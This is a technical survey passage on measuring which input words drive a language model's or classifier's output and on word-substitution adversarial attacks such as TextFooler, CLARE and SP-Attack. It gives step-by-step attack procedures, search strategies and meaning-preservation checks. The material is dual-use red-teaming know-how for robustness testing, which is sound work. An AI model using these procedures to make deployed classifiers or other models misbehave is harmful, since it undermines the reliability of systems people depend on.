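A high attention weight shows that the model drew on a position, but not how it used the information. After the first layer, each position also holds information from others, so some of the weight on "superb" may reflect information from "cast".

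In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang and colleagues found that words whose removal changed the next predicted word received between 1.7 and 4.1 times the average attention in Qwen-3.5-4B, so attention carries some information about influence. But when they suppressed the 5% of prompt tokens with the most attention, average accuracy fell in all four models they tested. In Gemma-3-27B, it fell from 78.5% to 67.9%. Many of the suppressed tokens were necessary to solve the problem.

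Basu and Chakraborty tested whether ranking tokens by attention or by gradient works better than picking them at random. For each ranking, they kept the top 20% of tokens, deleted the rest, and checked whether the model's prediction survived better than with the same number of random tokens. They tested seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. The gradient ranking did worse than random tokens more often than it did better in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, though sometimes only narrowly. The same was true of the attention ranking in 4 of the 28. The gradient ranking tended to put function words such as "a" at the top.

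How well attention did also depended on what Basu and Chakraborty did with the other 80% of the tokens. For Llama 3.2 on a dataset of logical inferences, tokens chosen by attention beat randomly chosen ones 86.4% of the time when the rest were deleted, but only 42.6% of the time when the rest were replaced with unrelated words. Either ranking therefore needs checking on the model and task being studied, by more than one method.

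Gradient and attention methods may also do worse when the evidence is spread out. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested several of them on Llama 3.1 8B, and all did much worse on long film reviews, where many words express the sentiment. The paper introduces a competing method, but the result is plausible because no single token in such a review matters much.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. To apply it to a sentence, imagine adding the words in a random order, each in its proper place, and noting how much the probability changes when word i arrives. The average change over all possible orders is the word's Shapley value:

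φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every subset S of the other words, and |S| is the number of words in it.

This solves the problem of "a superb, brilliant film". Suppose the positive probability is 0.95 with either adjective or both, and 0.50 with neither. Both adjectives have a deletion score of 0. But whichever is added first raises the probability by 0.45 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.225, the average over the two orders. The deletion score is still the better guide for choosing a single word to replace, because the other adjective will remain in place.

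The exact calculation takes 512 runs for the nine-word example and about 9 trillion for a 43-word news item, so testers sample subsets of the words instead. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) estimated the effects of 100 adjectives from 200 sampled subsets for each of 285 questions, which took 57,000 runs per model. Averaging the results over all the questions was enough to detect the strongest adjectives, but 200 samples are few for estimating 100 values on a single question.

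Random variation in the model's answers adds more noise. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares two remedies. Storing the first answer to each subset and reusing it keeps the formal guarantees, such as the values adding up to the total change, but the values then describe only one random draw. Averaging several answers to each subset gives steadier values, but without that guarantee, and requires more runs.

### Whether the score reflects the word or the damage

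The main objection to deletion and masking is that they can produce broken sentences, and a classifier trained on whole sentences has had little chance to learn how to label those. Deleting "superb" leaves "The plot is thin but the cast is", so the fall from 0.90 to 0.40 may partly reflect the broken sentence rather than the loss of the word.

Hase and colleagues give the extreme example of training BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then measuring each word's importance by masking it. The masked input is only the mask token, which never appeared in the training data, so the model's output for it depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random initial weights. Every word's score is calculated using that output, so two classifiers trained on the same words could give "superb" different scores for reasons unrelated to the word itself.

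Crothers and colleagues show the problem in a real classifier, which rated "The beautiful images and solemn words" as 99.1% positive. Masking the three most important words, "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", lowered the score to 71.7%. Masking two more words raised it to 94.8%, although only "words" was left. On short reviews, masking even two words produced internal representations far from any that the training data had produced.

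The objection is weaker when only one word is missing. Pham and colleagues deleted a single token from the inputs of three BERT classifiers, and accuracy fell by 1.1 to 4.9 points. When they deleted about half of the tokens, it fell by 16 to 26 points. Single deletions thus seldom change a classifier's label, though they may still disturb the probabilities used for the ranking. The objection applies more strongly to Shapley values, because most of the subsets used to compute them are missing many words.

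Hase and colleagues propose also training the model on copies of the training inputs with most of the tokens removed, so that fragments resemble inputs it was trained on. Accuracy on ordinary inputs dropped by only 0.7 points on average, and accuracy on fragments rose by up to 22.9 points. This helps a developer who is still training a model, but not someone testing a finished one, because the retrained version is a different model and may have different weaknesses.

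Another remedy is to fill the gap with a plausible word. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) uses BERT to propose words for the gap and averages the classifier's output over them, weighted by their probability under BERT. The sentences stay natural, but Pham and colleagues found that the method badly understates a word's influence when BERT can easily predict that word. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT assigns "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when that word is hidden. The method therefore compares the sentence almost entirely with itself and gives "hot" a score near 0, however much the classifier relies on it. The score stayed close to 0 even when they randomized the classifier's weights. BERT predicted the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time, so the flaw affects many words.

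### Swapping synonyms instead

Replacing a word with a synonym avoids much of the damage, since a well-chosen synonym leaves a normal sentence. It also tests the edit that matters for this kind of vulnerability. The score can be the largest fall that any synonym of the word causes:

s(i) = f(x) − (lowest f(x) with a synonym in place of i)

Suppose replacing "superb" with "excellent" lowers the positive probability from 0.90 to 0.88, while replacing "cast" with "ensemble" lowers it to 0.61. "Superb" then scores 0.02 and "cast" 0.29, the reverse of their order under deletion. The classifier's output depends on having some word of praise at the end of the sentence, though several would work, whereas it depends on the exact word "cast". A synonym test measures how much the output depends on the exact word, while deletion measures how much it depends on having such a word at all.

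Masking a word and replacing it with a near-synonym can change the output in the same way. Crothers and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly labelled a story about a Venezuelan recall vote as world news. Replacing "vote" with "election" changed the label to business news, and so did masking "vote".

Synonym scores also have weaknesses. They take n × k + 1 runs with k synonyms per word. They depend on good synonyms, since an awkward one damages the sentence too. Words such as "the" have no real synonyms, so they get no score. Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, described earlier, takes the same approach but uses near neighbours instead of strict synonyms.

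*Think or Step-by-Step?* (Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami, 2025) combines swaps with removal to study instructions that people add to a question to improve the answer, such as "Let's think step-by-step". Such wording may matter a good deal, since in nearly all the models Liu and Chu tested, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did.

For each word of an instruction, Gohari Sadr and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest synonyms and co-hyponyms, which are words from the same category, as "red" is for "green". They also removed the word entirely. After filters for grammar and similarity, about nine altered versions per word remained. They ran each version on 150 questions per dataset. The word's ZIP score is the percentage of altered prompts that gave a different answer from the original prompt:

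ZIP(i) = 100 × (altered runs with a different answer) / (all altered runs)

To check the method, they wrote 20 prompts with an obvious key word, such as "Say the word green". With GPT-4o mini, the ZIP score ranked the key word first in 18 of them. LIME, an older method that removes random groups of words and fits a linear model to the results, did so in 12.

On real tasks with GPT-4o mini, "step-by-step" had an importance score of 28.44 on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra questions, and 5.83 on the easier GSM8K. On Big Bench, where the model answered about 97% of questions correctly, the highest score was 3.80, for "think". Gohari Sadr and colleagues conclude that instructions matter more on hard tasks.

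Randomness in the answers may explain much of this. The study used a temperature of 0.5, at which answers to hard questions can change even when the prompt does not. On AQUA-RAT, the top three words of another instruction, "description", "ignore" and "irrelevant", all scored between 30.3 and 30.7. Three different words are unlikely to have such similar effects, and a high background rate of changed answers would produce similar scores. The study's significance test accounts for this background rate by comparing the altered prompts with repeated runs of the original, but the scores do not subtract it.

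A high ZIP score also doesn't by itself mean that a synonym changed the answer, because the score combines results for synonyms, co-hyponyms and removal. "Green" in "Say the word green", for instance, should score highly because replacing it with another color or removing it changes the instruction. Some cases look more like faults. After "unrelated" replaced "irrelevant" in "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information", GPT-4o mini overlooked numbers written as words and miscalculated. A tester looking for such failures should report the results for each type of change separately.

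### Words that affect a chain of reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, each word it writes can depend on every earlier one. Jiang and colleagues removed one earlier word at a time and compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, M is their average, and KL(P‖M) is the sum over all tokens of P × log(P/M). The result is 0 if the removal doesn't change the probabilities.

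They call a removed word a pivot word if its removal changes the most probable next token, and the token the model actually wrote is the most probable one either before or after the removal. In one case, Qwen-3.5-4B had written "While they are not a" and gave "complete" a probability of 14.4%. Removing an "and" from 17 words earlier cut this to 8.5%, so "significant", at 12.1%, became the most probable token. Small changes can easily reorder tokens with such similar probabilities, and many pivot words probably change the phrasing more than the answer.

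Testing every pair of words is slow because a chain of 300 words has 44,850 pairs. For whole responses, Jiang and colleagues therefore remove one word at a time from the prompt and measure how much the average log-probability per token of the model's existing response changes. This needs only one scoring run per prompt word and no new text.

### Asking the model

Asking a model which words affect its output takes less computation, but the answers are unreliable. Jiang and colleagues marked each pivot word in the text and asked the same model whether deleting it would change the next word. The correct answer was always yes, but across four models and three benchmarks, the answer was no for 10.7% to 79.7% of the pivot words. The range was 31.3% to 79.7% for the two Qwen models and 10.7% to 46.4% for the two Gemma models. Larger models were not consistently more accurate.

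A model that answered yes to every question would have a rate of 0%, so a low rate doesn't prove self-knowledge. But the high rates show that a model's answer of no is poor evidence that a word has no influence.

For whole responses, the models' answers denied the dependence for 9.1% to 68.0% of the influential prompt words. This result is harder to interpret because the question came with guidance that common words such as "the" are almost always filler.

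The models' answers may reflect which words ought to matter rather than which words affected the output. Three of the researchers examined 150 pivot words that Qwen-3.5-4B had classified as having no influence, and judged 87% of them unnecessary to the reasoning. Each researcher labelled a different 50 words, so we don't know how often they would have agreed.

The models' judgments were still useful for deciding which influential words were unnecessary. For the suppression experiment described earlier, Jiang and colleagues ranked the prompt words by measured influence and suppressed the highest-ranked word that the model labeled inert. This raised Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy on GSM8K from 72.3% to 81.2%, the largest gain in the study. The average gain over five benchmarks was between 1.1 and 3.9 points, depending on the model.

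Both the ranking and the model's judgment contributed. When the researchers suppressed the most influential word without asking the model, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 44.2%, probably because that word was often a number in the problem. When they suppressed a random lower-ranked word that the model had called inert, accuracy was 75.6%.

Training may make models better at predicting which parts of an input affect their output. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models to predict whether removing part of an input, such as a hint that names an answer, would change the output. Models learned to predict their own behaviour better than other models trained to predict it. Before training, they often could not make these predictions. The training examples came from removing parts of inputs and rerunning the model, so this approach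 also depends on measurement.

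## Generating substitutes that keep the meaning

After ranking the words of an input, a tester needs possible replacements for each word near the top. A longer list of replacements gives the tester more chances to change the output, but usually contains more words that change the meaning. Most replacements come from thesauri, word embeddings, models that fill in blanks, or large models that testers ask for synonyms.

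### Thesauri

WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. People compiled it, so most entries are accurate, and looking up a word takes almost no computation. But its lists are short, and Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* that it has no synonyms for many words, such as proper nouns.

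Zang and colleagues find substitutes with HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. They let one word replace another if both are the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. This yields more candidates than WordNet does. They expect words with identical sememes to mean the same thing, but 2,000 sememes probably can't capture every difference among 100,000 words. Proper nouns look especially risky. If two cities had the same sememes, swapping their names in a question could change the correct answer.

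A thesaurus also doesn't show which sense a word has in a particular sentence. Roth and colleagues find that words from synonym lists often read strangely for this reason, and that extra filters don't help much.

### Neighbours in embedding space

A tester can instead take the words whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the original word's. This gives as many candidates as the tester wants for any word. But antonyms often appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings are often close together. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold".

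Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, looked up the nearest neighbours of some words in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings. Those of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and those of "east" included "west". Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts finished embeddings using lists of synonyms and antonyms. If d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two words, counter-fitting minimizes the sum of three penalties:

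- For each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which pushes them apart until their cosine similarity is 0 or less.
- For each pair of synonyms, d, which pulls them together.
- For each pair of words that started out close, max(0, new d − old d), which discourages them from drifting apart.

Counter-fitting took less than two minutes on a laptop with 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs. The nearest neighbours of "expensive" became "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The rank correlation between GloVe's similarities and human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58. A stronger set of embeddings reached 0.74 after counter-fitting, close to the 0.78 for an average human rater.

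The new neighbours of "British" still included "London" and "BBC", and even the stronger embeddings rated "dinner" and "breakfast" as far too similar. Each word also has only one embedding for all its senses. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a neighbour such as "broke" fits the wrong sense of "poor".

### Words predicted from context

BERT was trained to fill in blanks, so it can propose words that suit a particular sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, BAE, masks a word and takes BERT's 50 most probable replacements. It then drops any that are a different part of speech or that lower the whole sentence's similarity to the original below 0.8. Without these filters, BAE could replace "good" in "the food was good" with "bad", which fits the blank just as well.

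*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to generate substitutes without masking the original word. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT could just as easily suggest "dog". Leaving the words unmasked also lets BERT generate candidates for every position in a single pass. Some candidates are still antonyms, so the method uses a dictionary to remove them for sentiment tasks. The published examples vary in quality. In one, "highly recommend" becomes "inordinately recommend", which sounds unnatural. In another, replacing "story" with "plot" in a scathing review of a Jane Austen adaptation changed the label from negative to positive.

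CLARE, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, combines both requirements in one rule. A word z is a candidate only if

p(z | the sentence with a gap) > k and similarity(original, new sentence) > ℓ

CLARE picks the candidate that gives the correct label the lowest probability. Raising k or ℓ produces better sentences but fewer successful attacks. CLARE can also insert a word or merge two words into one, as in the paper's examples of adding "highly" before "recommend" and shortening "New York" to "York". Neither of these changes is a synonym substitution.

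Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the methods, including TextFooler, which takes its candidates from counter-fitted embeddings, on news items with a BERT classifier. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, was 62.8 for the original items.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 0.69 |
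| TextFooler with a language-model filter | 23.1% | 21.9% | 144.6 | 0.74 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.76 |

TextFooler's success rate fell by more than half when a filter removed substitute words to which GPT-2 assigned low probability in context. Much of its success therefore seems to have depended on words that didn't fit the sentence.

Context-based methods have drawbacks too. They need a second model, and Roth and colleagues note that a tester can't reuse one document's candidates in another. These methods may also be weaker against classifiers built on the same model. When Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked a BERT classifier of film reviews, replacements from BAE lowered its accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1%, while TextFooler lowered it to 30.7%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that substitutes generated by BERT don't disturb a BERT classifier's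 internal representations enough.

### Asking a large model for synonyms

When a large language model chooses the substitutes, it can use the whole sentence to work out which sense of a word is meant, and it may recognize names and fixed expressions that should not be changed. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes a simple attack in which the attacker tells the model under test to replace words in an input with synonyms while keeping the meaning, then runs the model on the result. If the model still classifies it correctly, the attacker tries again, up to twenty times.

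This attack needs neither a ranking nor a list of candidates. But if the model changes several words at once, a success doesn't show which one mattered. SECA rewrites whole prompts, so it doesn't isolate single words either. To measure single words, a tester should ask for synonyms of one marked word and save the list, since the model may give a different one next time. The tester should also check that each synonym keeps the meaning, since GPT-4 replaced "trading" with "market manipulation".

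### TextFooler step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which became the usual baseline for later attacks. It needs only the model's output probabilities, and works as follows:

1. Compute each word's deletion score. If a deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new label's probability to the score.
2. Rank the words by this score and drop function words such as "the".
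3. For the highest-ranked word, collect up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in counter-fitted embeddings.
4. Keep the neighbours that are the same part of speech as the original.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, discard it if the sentence's meaning has shifted too far by an automatic similarity score, and run the model on the rest.
6. If any candidate changes the label, stop and return the one whose sentence is most similar to the original. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most, and return to step 3 with the next word.

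The main results against BERT classifiers were these:

| Inputs | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Model runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Long film reviews | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| News items | 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Logical inferences (SNLI) | 8 words | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

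These percentages amount to about three changed words in a short film review and nine in a news item, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of changing a single word.

Jin and colleagues describe three common faults in the output. A substitute can have the wrong sense, as when "shows the ransom money" became "testify the ransom money". It can be the wrong part of speech, as when "motorcycle" replaced "biking". And a change that is harmless in one task can alter the correct answer in another. Replacing "kid" with "girl" rarely affects whether a review is positive, but "a girl is running" doesn't follow from a sentence about a kid.

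The sentence-similarity filter catches some bad candidates. Without it, "expressive" faces became "diction" faces, and accuracy on short film reviews fell to 6.2% instead of 11.5%. But in one of the paper's examples of the filter working well, "place" becomes "spot" in "melrose place", so the phrase no longer refers to the television series *Melrose Place*.

The paper also describes the filter inconsistently. In the text, the filter compares each new sentence with the original, but in the printed algorithm it compares each new sentence with the current version, which may already contain several changes. Under the algorithm's version, each change could pass the filter while the sentence drifts further from its original meaning. Anyone implementing the method should compare with the original.

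### The example continued

Applying the same steps to "The plot is thin but the cast is superb" shows how the changes build up. These probabilities are also invented and replace the earlier ones for the same swaps.

The classifier gives the sentence a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the nine deletions put "superb" first and "cast" second. Suppose three candidates for "superb" pass the filters:

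| Replacement for "superb" | Positive probability |
|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.91 |
| "fine" | 0.66 |
| "splendid" | 0.58 |

None of the substitutes for "splendid" brings the probability of the positive label below 0.5, so TextFooler keeps the word and moves on to "cast". The only substitute for "cast" that passes the filters is "ensemble". "The plot is thin but the ensemble is splendid" has a positive probability of 0.44, so the label flips to negative.

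This took 14 runs of the model: one for the original sentence, nine for the deletions, three for "superb" and one for "cast". But the search didn't include "ensemble" with "superb" still in place, so it doesn't show whether one change would have been enough. One more run would settle that, and a tester interested in single words should always do it.

Someone who saw only labels couldn't tell that "splendid" was the most promising replacement for "superb". SSPAttack and TextHoaxer, two attacks that *Confidence Elicitation* describes, therefore replace many words until the label flips, then make the sentence more similar to the original while keeping the new label. *LBA* (2026) also works from labels alone and adds a fixed limit on the number of model runs.

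### Greedy, beam and genetic search

If each of W words has T substitutes, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions of the input. Four words with three substitutes each give 255 versions, but 20 words with five each give almost 4 quadrillion. Every search method therefore tries only some of the combinations.

- Greedy search tries every substitute at every position, keeps the single best change, and repeats the process on the new sentence. The number of runs grows with W² × T.
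- Beam search does the same but keeps the best b sentences after each round, which multiplies the cost by about b. It can recover when the best first change leads nowhere.
- Genetic search maintains a population of altered sentences. In each generation it combines words from pairs of sentences, favouring those closest to changing the label, and then replaces a random word in each new sentence with its most damaging substitute.
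- Importance ranking, as in TextFooler, fixes the order of the words in advance and visits each once. The number of runs grows with W × T.

Papers that introduce a search method often also change the source of candidates, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) therefore ran each search method on the same candidates. The table gives success rates against BERT with candidates from counter-fitted embeddings, followed by the average number of model runs per successful attack.

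| Search | Yelp business reviews (long) | Short film reviews | SNLI (very short) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 17.6% (12) | 18.3% (5) |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 17.0% (29) | 18.5% (22) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 20.6% (35) | 19.8% (7) |
| Beam, b = 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 21.8% (175) | 20.1% (18) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 21.8% (516) | 20.0% (78) |

On the long reviews, ranking needed about a quarter as many runs as greedy search, but its success rate was 5.8 points lower. It also changed twice as many words in the reviews it flipped (6.9% against 3.4%), which makes a change of meaning more likely. On SNLI, ranking took three times as many runs as greedy search, because it has to delete each word in turn before it tries any substitutes. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for inputs of a sentence or two and ranking for anything longer than a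 few sentences. Genetic search was rarely worth the runs it needed, since it beat beam search in only one of their 15 comparisons.

Random order did surprisingly well in Yoo and colleagues' tests, whereas Jin and colleagues found that it made their attack much less effective. On news items, their attack left accuracy at 80.8% when it changed random words and 12.5% when it changed ranked ones. The results are compatible because Jin and colleagues fixed the share of words changed, while Yoo and colleagues let the search continue through the whole input. Ranking matters most when the tester can change only a few words.

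The source of the candidate words affected the success rate much more than the search method did. On Yelp, greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of reviews with embedding neighbours, 63.2% with WordNet and 93.2% with HowNet, though the similarity filters also differed somewhat. A list with many loose synonyms would also produce a high rate, so HowNet isn't necessarily the best source.

One round of greedy search is enough for single-word changes. It tries every candidate at every position, so it finds every single-word adversarial input that the candidate lists allow. With ten candidates for each word of a 43-word news item, this takes 430 runs. Beam and genetic search are useful only for combinations of changes.

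### SP-Attack: one word from a list of fifty

Xu and colleagues designed SP-Attack to change exactly one word, and it doesn't look for synonyms at all. It first estimates κ, the share of inputs that a word can flip, for the whole vocabulary, and keeps the 50 words with the highest values. To attack a sentence, it puts each of these words in each position, which gives 2,150 versions of a 43-word news item. It runs the classifier on versions drawn from this pool until it has found 50 that change the label or the pool is empty. It then returns the one with the highest score:

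score = 3 × (cosine similarity to the original) − 20 × (new perplexity / original perplexity)

These weights heavily favour fluency. A 15% rise in perplexity lowers the score as much as a fall in similarity from 1 to 0. SP-Attack may therefore choose a fluent sentence with a different meaning over a slightly clumsier one that is closer to the original. Requiring similarity above 0.8 limits how far the meaning can change, but human raters still have to check how many of the results keep their correct label.

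The table below gives the attacks' success rates against a BERT classifier on film reviews. The last two columns give the share of each attack's successes in which it changed only one word.

| Attack | Success rate, film reviews | One-word share, film reviews | One-word share, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 41.3% | 66.6% | 35.8% |
| TextFooler | 72.4% | 49.2% | 17.0% |
| CLARE | 90.0% | 66.2% | 38.6% |
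| SP-Attack | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |

On news text, CLARE succeeded slightly more often than SP-Attack. Across four datasets and two classifiers, SP-Attack matched or beat the best of the other attacks in half of the eight comparisons, although the others could change any number of words.

The one-word shares for TextFooler and BAE probably understate how often changing one word would have been enough. Both methods set the order in which they try words in advance and keep a change even if it doesn't flip the label, so they succeed with one word only when the first word they change flips it. CLARE compares its options at every position before making its first change, which may partly explain why its share on news is more than twice TextFooler's.

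Xu and colleagues describe SP-Attack as more efficient than the other attacks without counting the computation needed to build its word list. To estimate κ, the attacker must run the classifier on many altered versions of every sentence in a sample before attacking anything. The list is therefore worth building mainly for someone who will reuse it many times or can accept a rougher estimate. Building it also requires white-box access, but anyone can use the finished list, and Xu and colleagues warn that an insider could leak it.

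### A shared catalogue of changes

Published success rates for the same attack can differ a lot. Against BERT classifiers of news items, TextFooler's success rate was about 87% based on the accuracies Jin and colleagues report, 65.2% in tests by Xu and colleagues, and 56.1% in tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues. Different similarity thresholds probably explain much of this, but different classifiers and samples may also have contributed.

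Similar problems affect simpler tests, in which researchers make a fixed type of change and measure the loss of accuracy. Each team usually writes its own code, so "typos" may mean different edits in different studies. Tran's *perturber* (2026), free software from IBM, offers a shared catalogue of 68 text changes in 11 families. Each change has a name, a definition and a list of settings. The user applies one type of change at a time and supplies a seed, a number that fixes any random choices. The same text, change, settings and seed always produce the same output, except for changes that call a language model. Two teams can then be sure that they gave their models identical inputs, so any difference in the results must come from something else.

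The word-level changes include a WordNet synonym swap that accounts for the word's sense in context, British spellings, contractions, typos and confusions such as "their" for "there". Tran used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to check whether the changed texts kept their meaning. It classified all the formatting changes as keeping the meaning, but only 74% of the word-level ones. The test used just six original texts, so these rates are rough.

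A model correctly chose wind when asked which option was not a form of precipitation, but chose snow after a typo changed "of" to "off". Similar word confusions changed about fifty answers per model on this set of 1,172 school science questions, but average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point because some wrong answers became right.

The catalogue standardizes the changes but leaves the dataset, the scoring and the search to the tester. The catalogue's synonym swap can replace several words in one call, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a single word. It also picks synonyms without using the model's output, so the results describe average-case robustness, meaning performance on ordinary rewordings. Measuring worst-case robustness, or performance on the most damaging rewording a search can find, still requires a method like the ones above.

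## Checking that the meaning was kept

Suppose a tester replaces "superb" with "fine" in "The plot is thin but the cast is superb", and the classifier's label changes from positive to negative. The attack program counts this as a success, but the new review is lukewarm at best. A careful reader might also call it negative, in which case the new label is correct.

Substitutes that change the meaning are overrepresented among the successes, meaning the substitutes that change the model's answer, because a change in meaning is more likely to change the output. Suppose 1,000 substitutes pass the automatic filters, and 100 of them change the meaning. The model changes its answer for half of those 100, as it should, and for 5% of the other 900. The tester then counts 95 successes, but only 45 of them are faults in the model. More than half of the successes are false, even though the filters were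 right about 90% of the substitutes. Testers therefore need to check the successes specifically, and not just a sample of everything that passed the filters.

### Why similarity is not equivalence

The usual automatic check is a similarity threshold for sentence embeddings, such as the 0.8 that Xu and colleagues used. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, a method that rewords exam questions until a model answers them wrongly, show how this check can fail. If two questions ask for p and differ only in that one gives "24 = 2p" and the other "24 = 3p", a similarity measure would rate them as close, but the answers are 12 and 8. The question "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" has the same answer as the first one but shares far fewer words with it, so a threshold could easily reject this rewording and accept the question with "24 = 3p".

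A fixed threshold probably also becomes less strict as texts get longer. Replacing one word changes a ninth of a nine-word sentence, but in a 215-word review the other 214 words stay the same, so the embedding barely moves even if a new word like "dreadful" changes the meaning.

### What stricter thresholds did to success rates

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether the changes made by two synonym attacks preserved the original meaning. Ten people rated each pair of texts from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an attack based on genetic search averaged 2.70, both below the study's threshold of 4 ("agree"). In one successful TextFooler attack, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive. In another, a "riveting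 and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words. (They give TextFooler's own limit as 0.5, while the paper by Jin and colleagues gives 0.7.) It also required 0.98 between the old and new sentences, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. They chose both thresholds by asking people to rate examples at different levels of similarity. Against BERT classifiers, the results were these:

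| Inputs | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, stricter version | Meaning rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41, 4.06 |
| Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05, 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37, 4.18 |
| Logical inferences (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated |
| Logical inferences (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated |

The word threshold had the largest effect. On short film reviews, the success rate was 10.6% with all the checks in place. It rose to 52.9% without the word threshold, to 28.7% without the sentence threshold, and to only 11.6% without the grammar checker.

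Morris and colleagues conclude that models of that time were relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. The low rates may overstate that robustness, because a strict threshold also rejects good substitutes. People rated the word pairs without seeing a sentence, and some pairs below 0.9 would have been harmless in a particular context. The rate with perfect filters is therefore probably between the two columns. Individual changes can also fail to keep the meaning even when the average rating is above 4. For example, one change that passed the strict filters turned a film's "clever bits" into "clever traits".

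TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than the genetic attack's, but the same experiments show that this advantage came from its looser filters. With identical filters, the genetic search did slightly better, by 12.0% to 10.6% under the strict thresholds and 95.0% to 91.1% under the loose ones.

The 0.98 threshold needs checking before reuse in another test, because the same number can be strict with one sentence-embedding program and lenient with another. TextFooler and its stricter version used different programs.

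### Grammar and perplexity

Rule-based grammar checkers find errors that people rarely make. Morris and colleagues ran one on TextFooler's successful attacks, and in 50% of them it found more errors in the altered text than in the original. One example is "a grates, lanky flick", which was originally "a grating, emaciated flick". The checker can't flag "Gargantuan character interaction", which replaced "Great character interaction", because the phrase is grammatical.

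Perplexity is better at catching odd word choices like this one, but it measures only how natural the text is. "The plot is thin but the cast is dreadful" reads naturally, so it can pass the check even if the original praised the cast. A correct but rare synonym raises the perplexity and may fail. A fixed limit is also hard to set. Liang and colleagues allow a perplexity of up to 60, but the unaltered news items used to test CLARE averaged 62.8. Comparing each altered text with its original avoids this problem.

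Neither check would reject replacing "superb" with "fine" or "2p" with "3p". Both are still useful for removing broken sentences, which could change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the synonym.

### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Liang and colleagues treat two prompts as equivalent only if each entails the other. Replacing "superb" with "fine" fails this test because, on an ordinary reading, a superb cast is also fine, but a fine cast need not be superb. The earlier replacement of "kid" with "girl" fails in the opposite direction. A check in only one direction could accept either substitute, depending on the direction.

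A tester can automate this check with a classifier trained to recognize entailment, but such classifiers are also sensitive to word changes that preserve meaning. TextFooler changed one classifier's output on almost every input that it had classified correctly. Some of the substitutions did alter the correct answer, but others probably did not. A search that tries many substitutes may find one that causes errors in both the model under test and the entailment classifier.

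A question makes no claim to accept, so the tester can instead ask whether every correct answer to the first question also correctly answers the second, and vice versa. The two equations fail this test.

### A language model as judge

SECA uses GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, to check each reworded question. The checker sees the correct answer to the original and applies five conditions:

- each version entails the other;
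- the new version adds no information;
- it omits nothing essential;
- it keeps the meaning;
- it has the same correct answer.

A rewording passes only if it meets all five.

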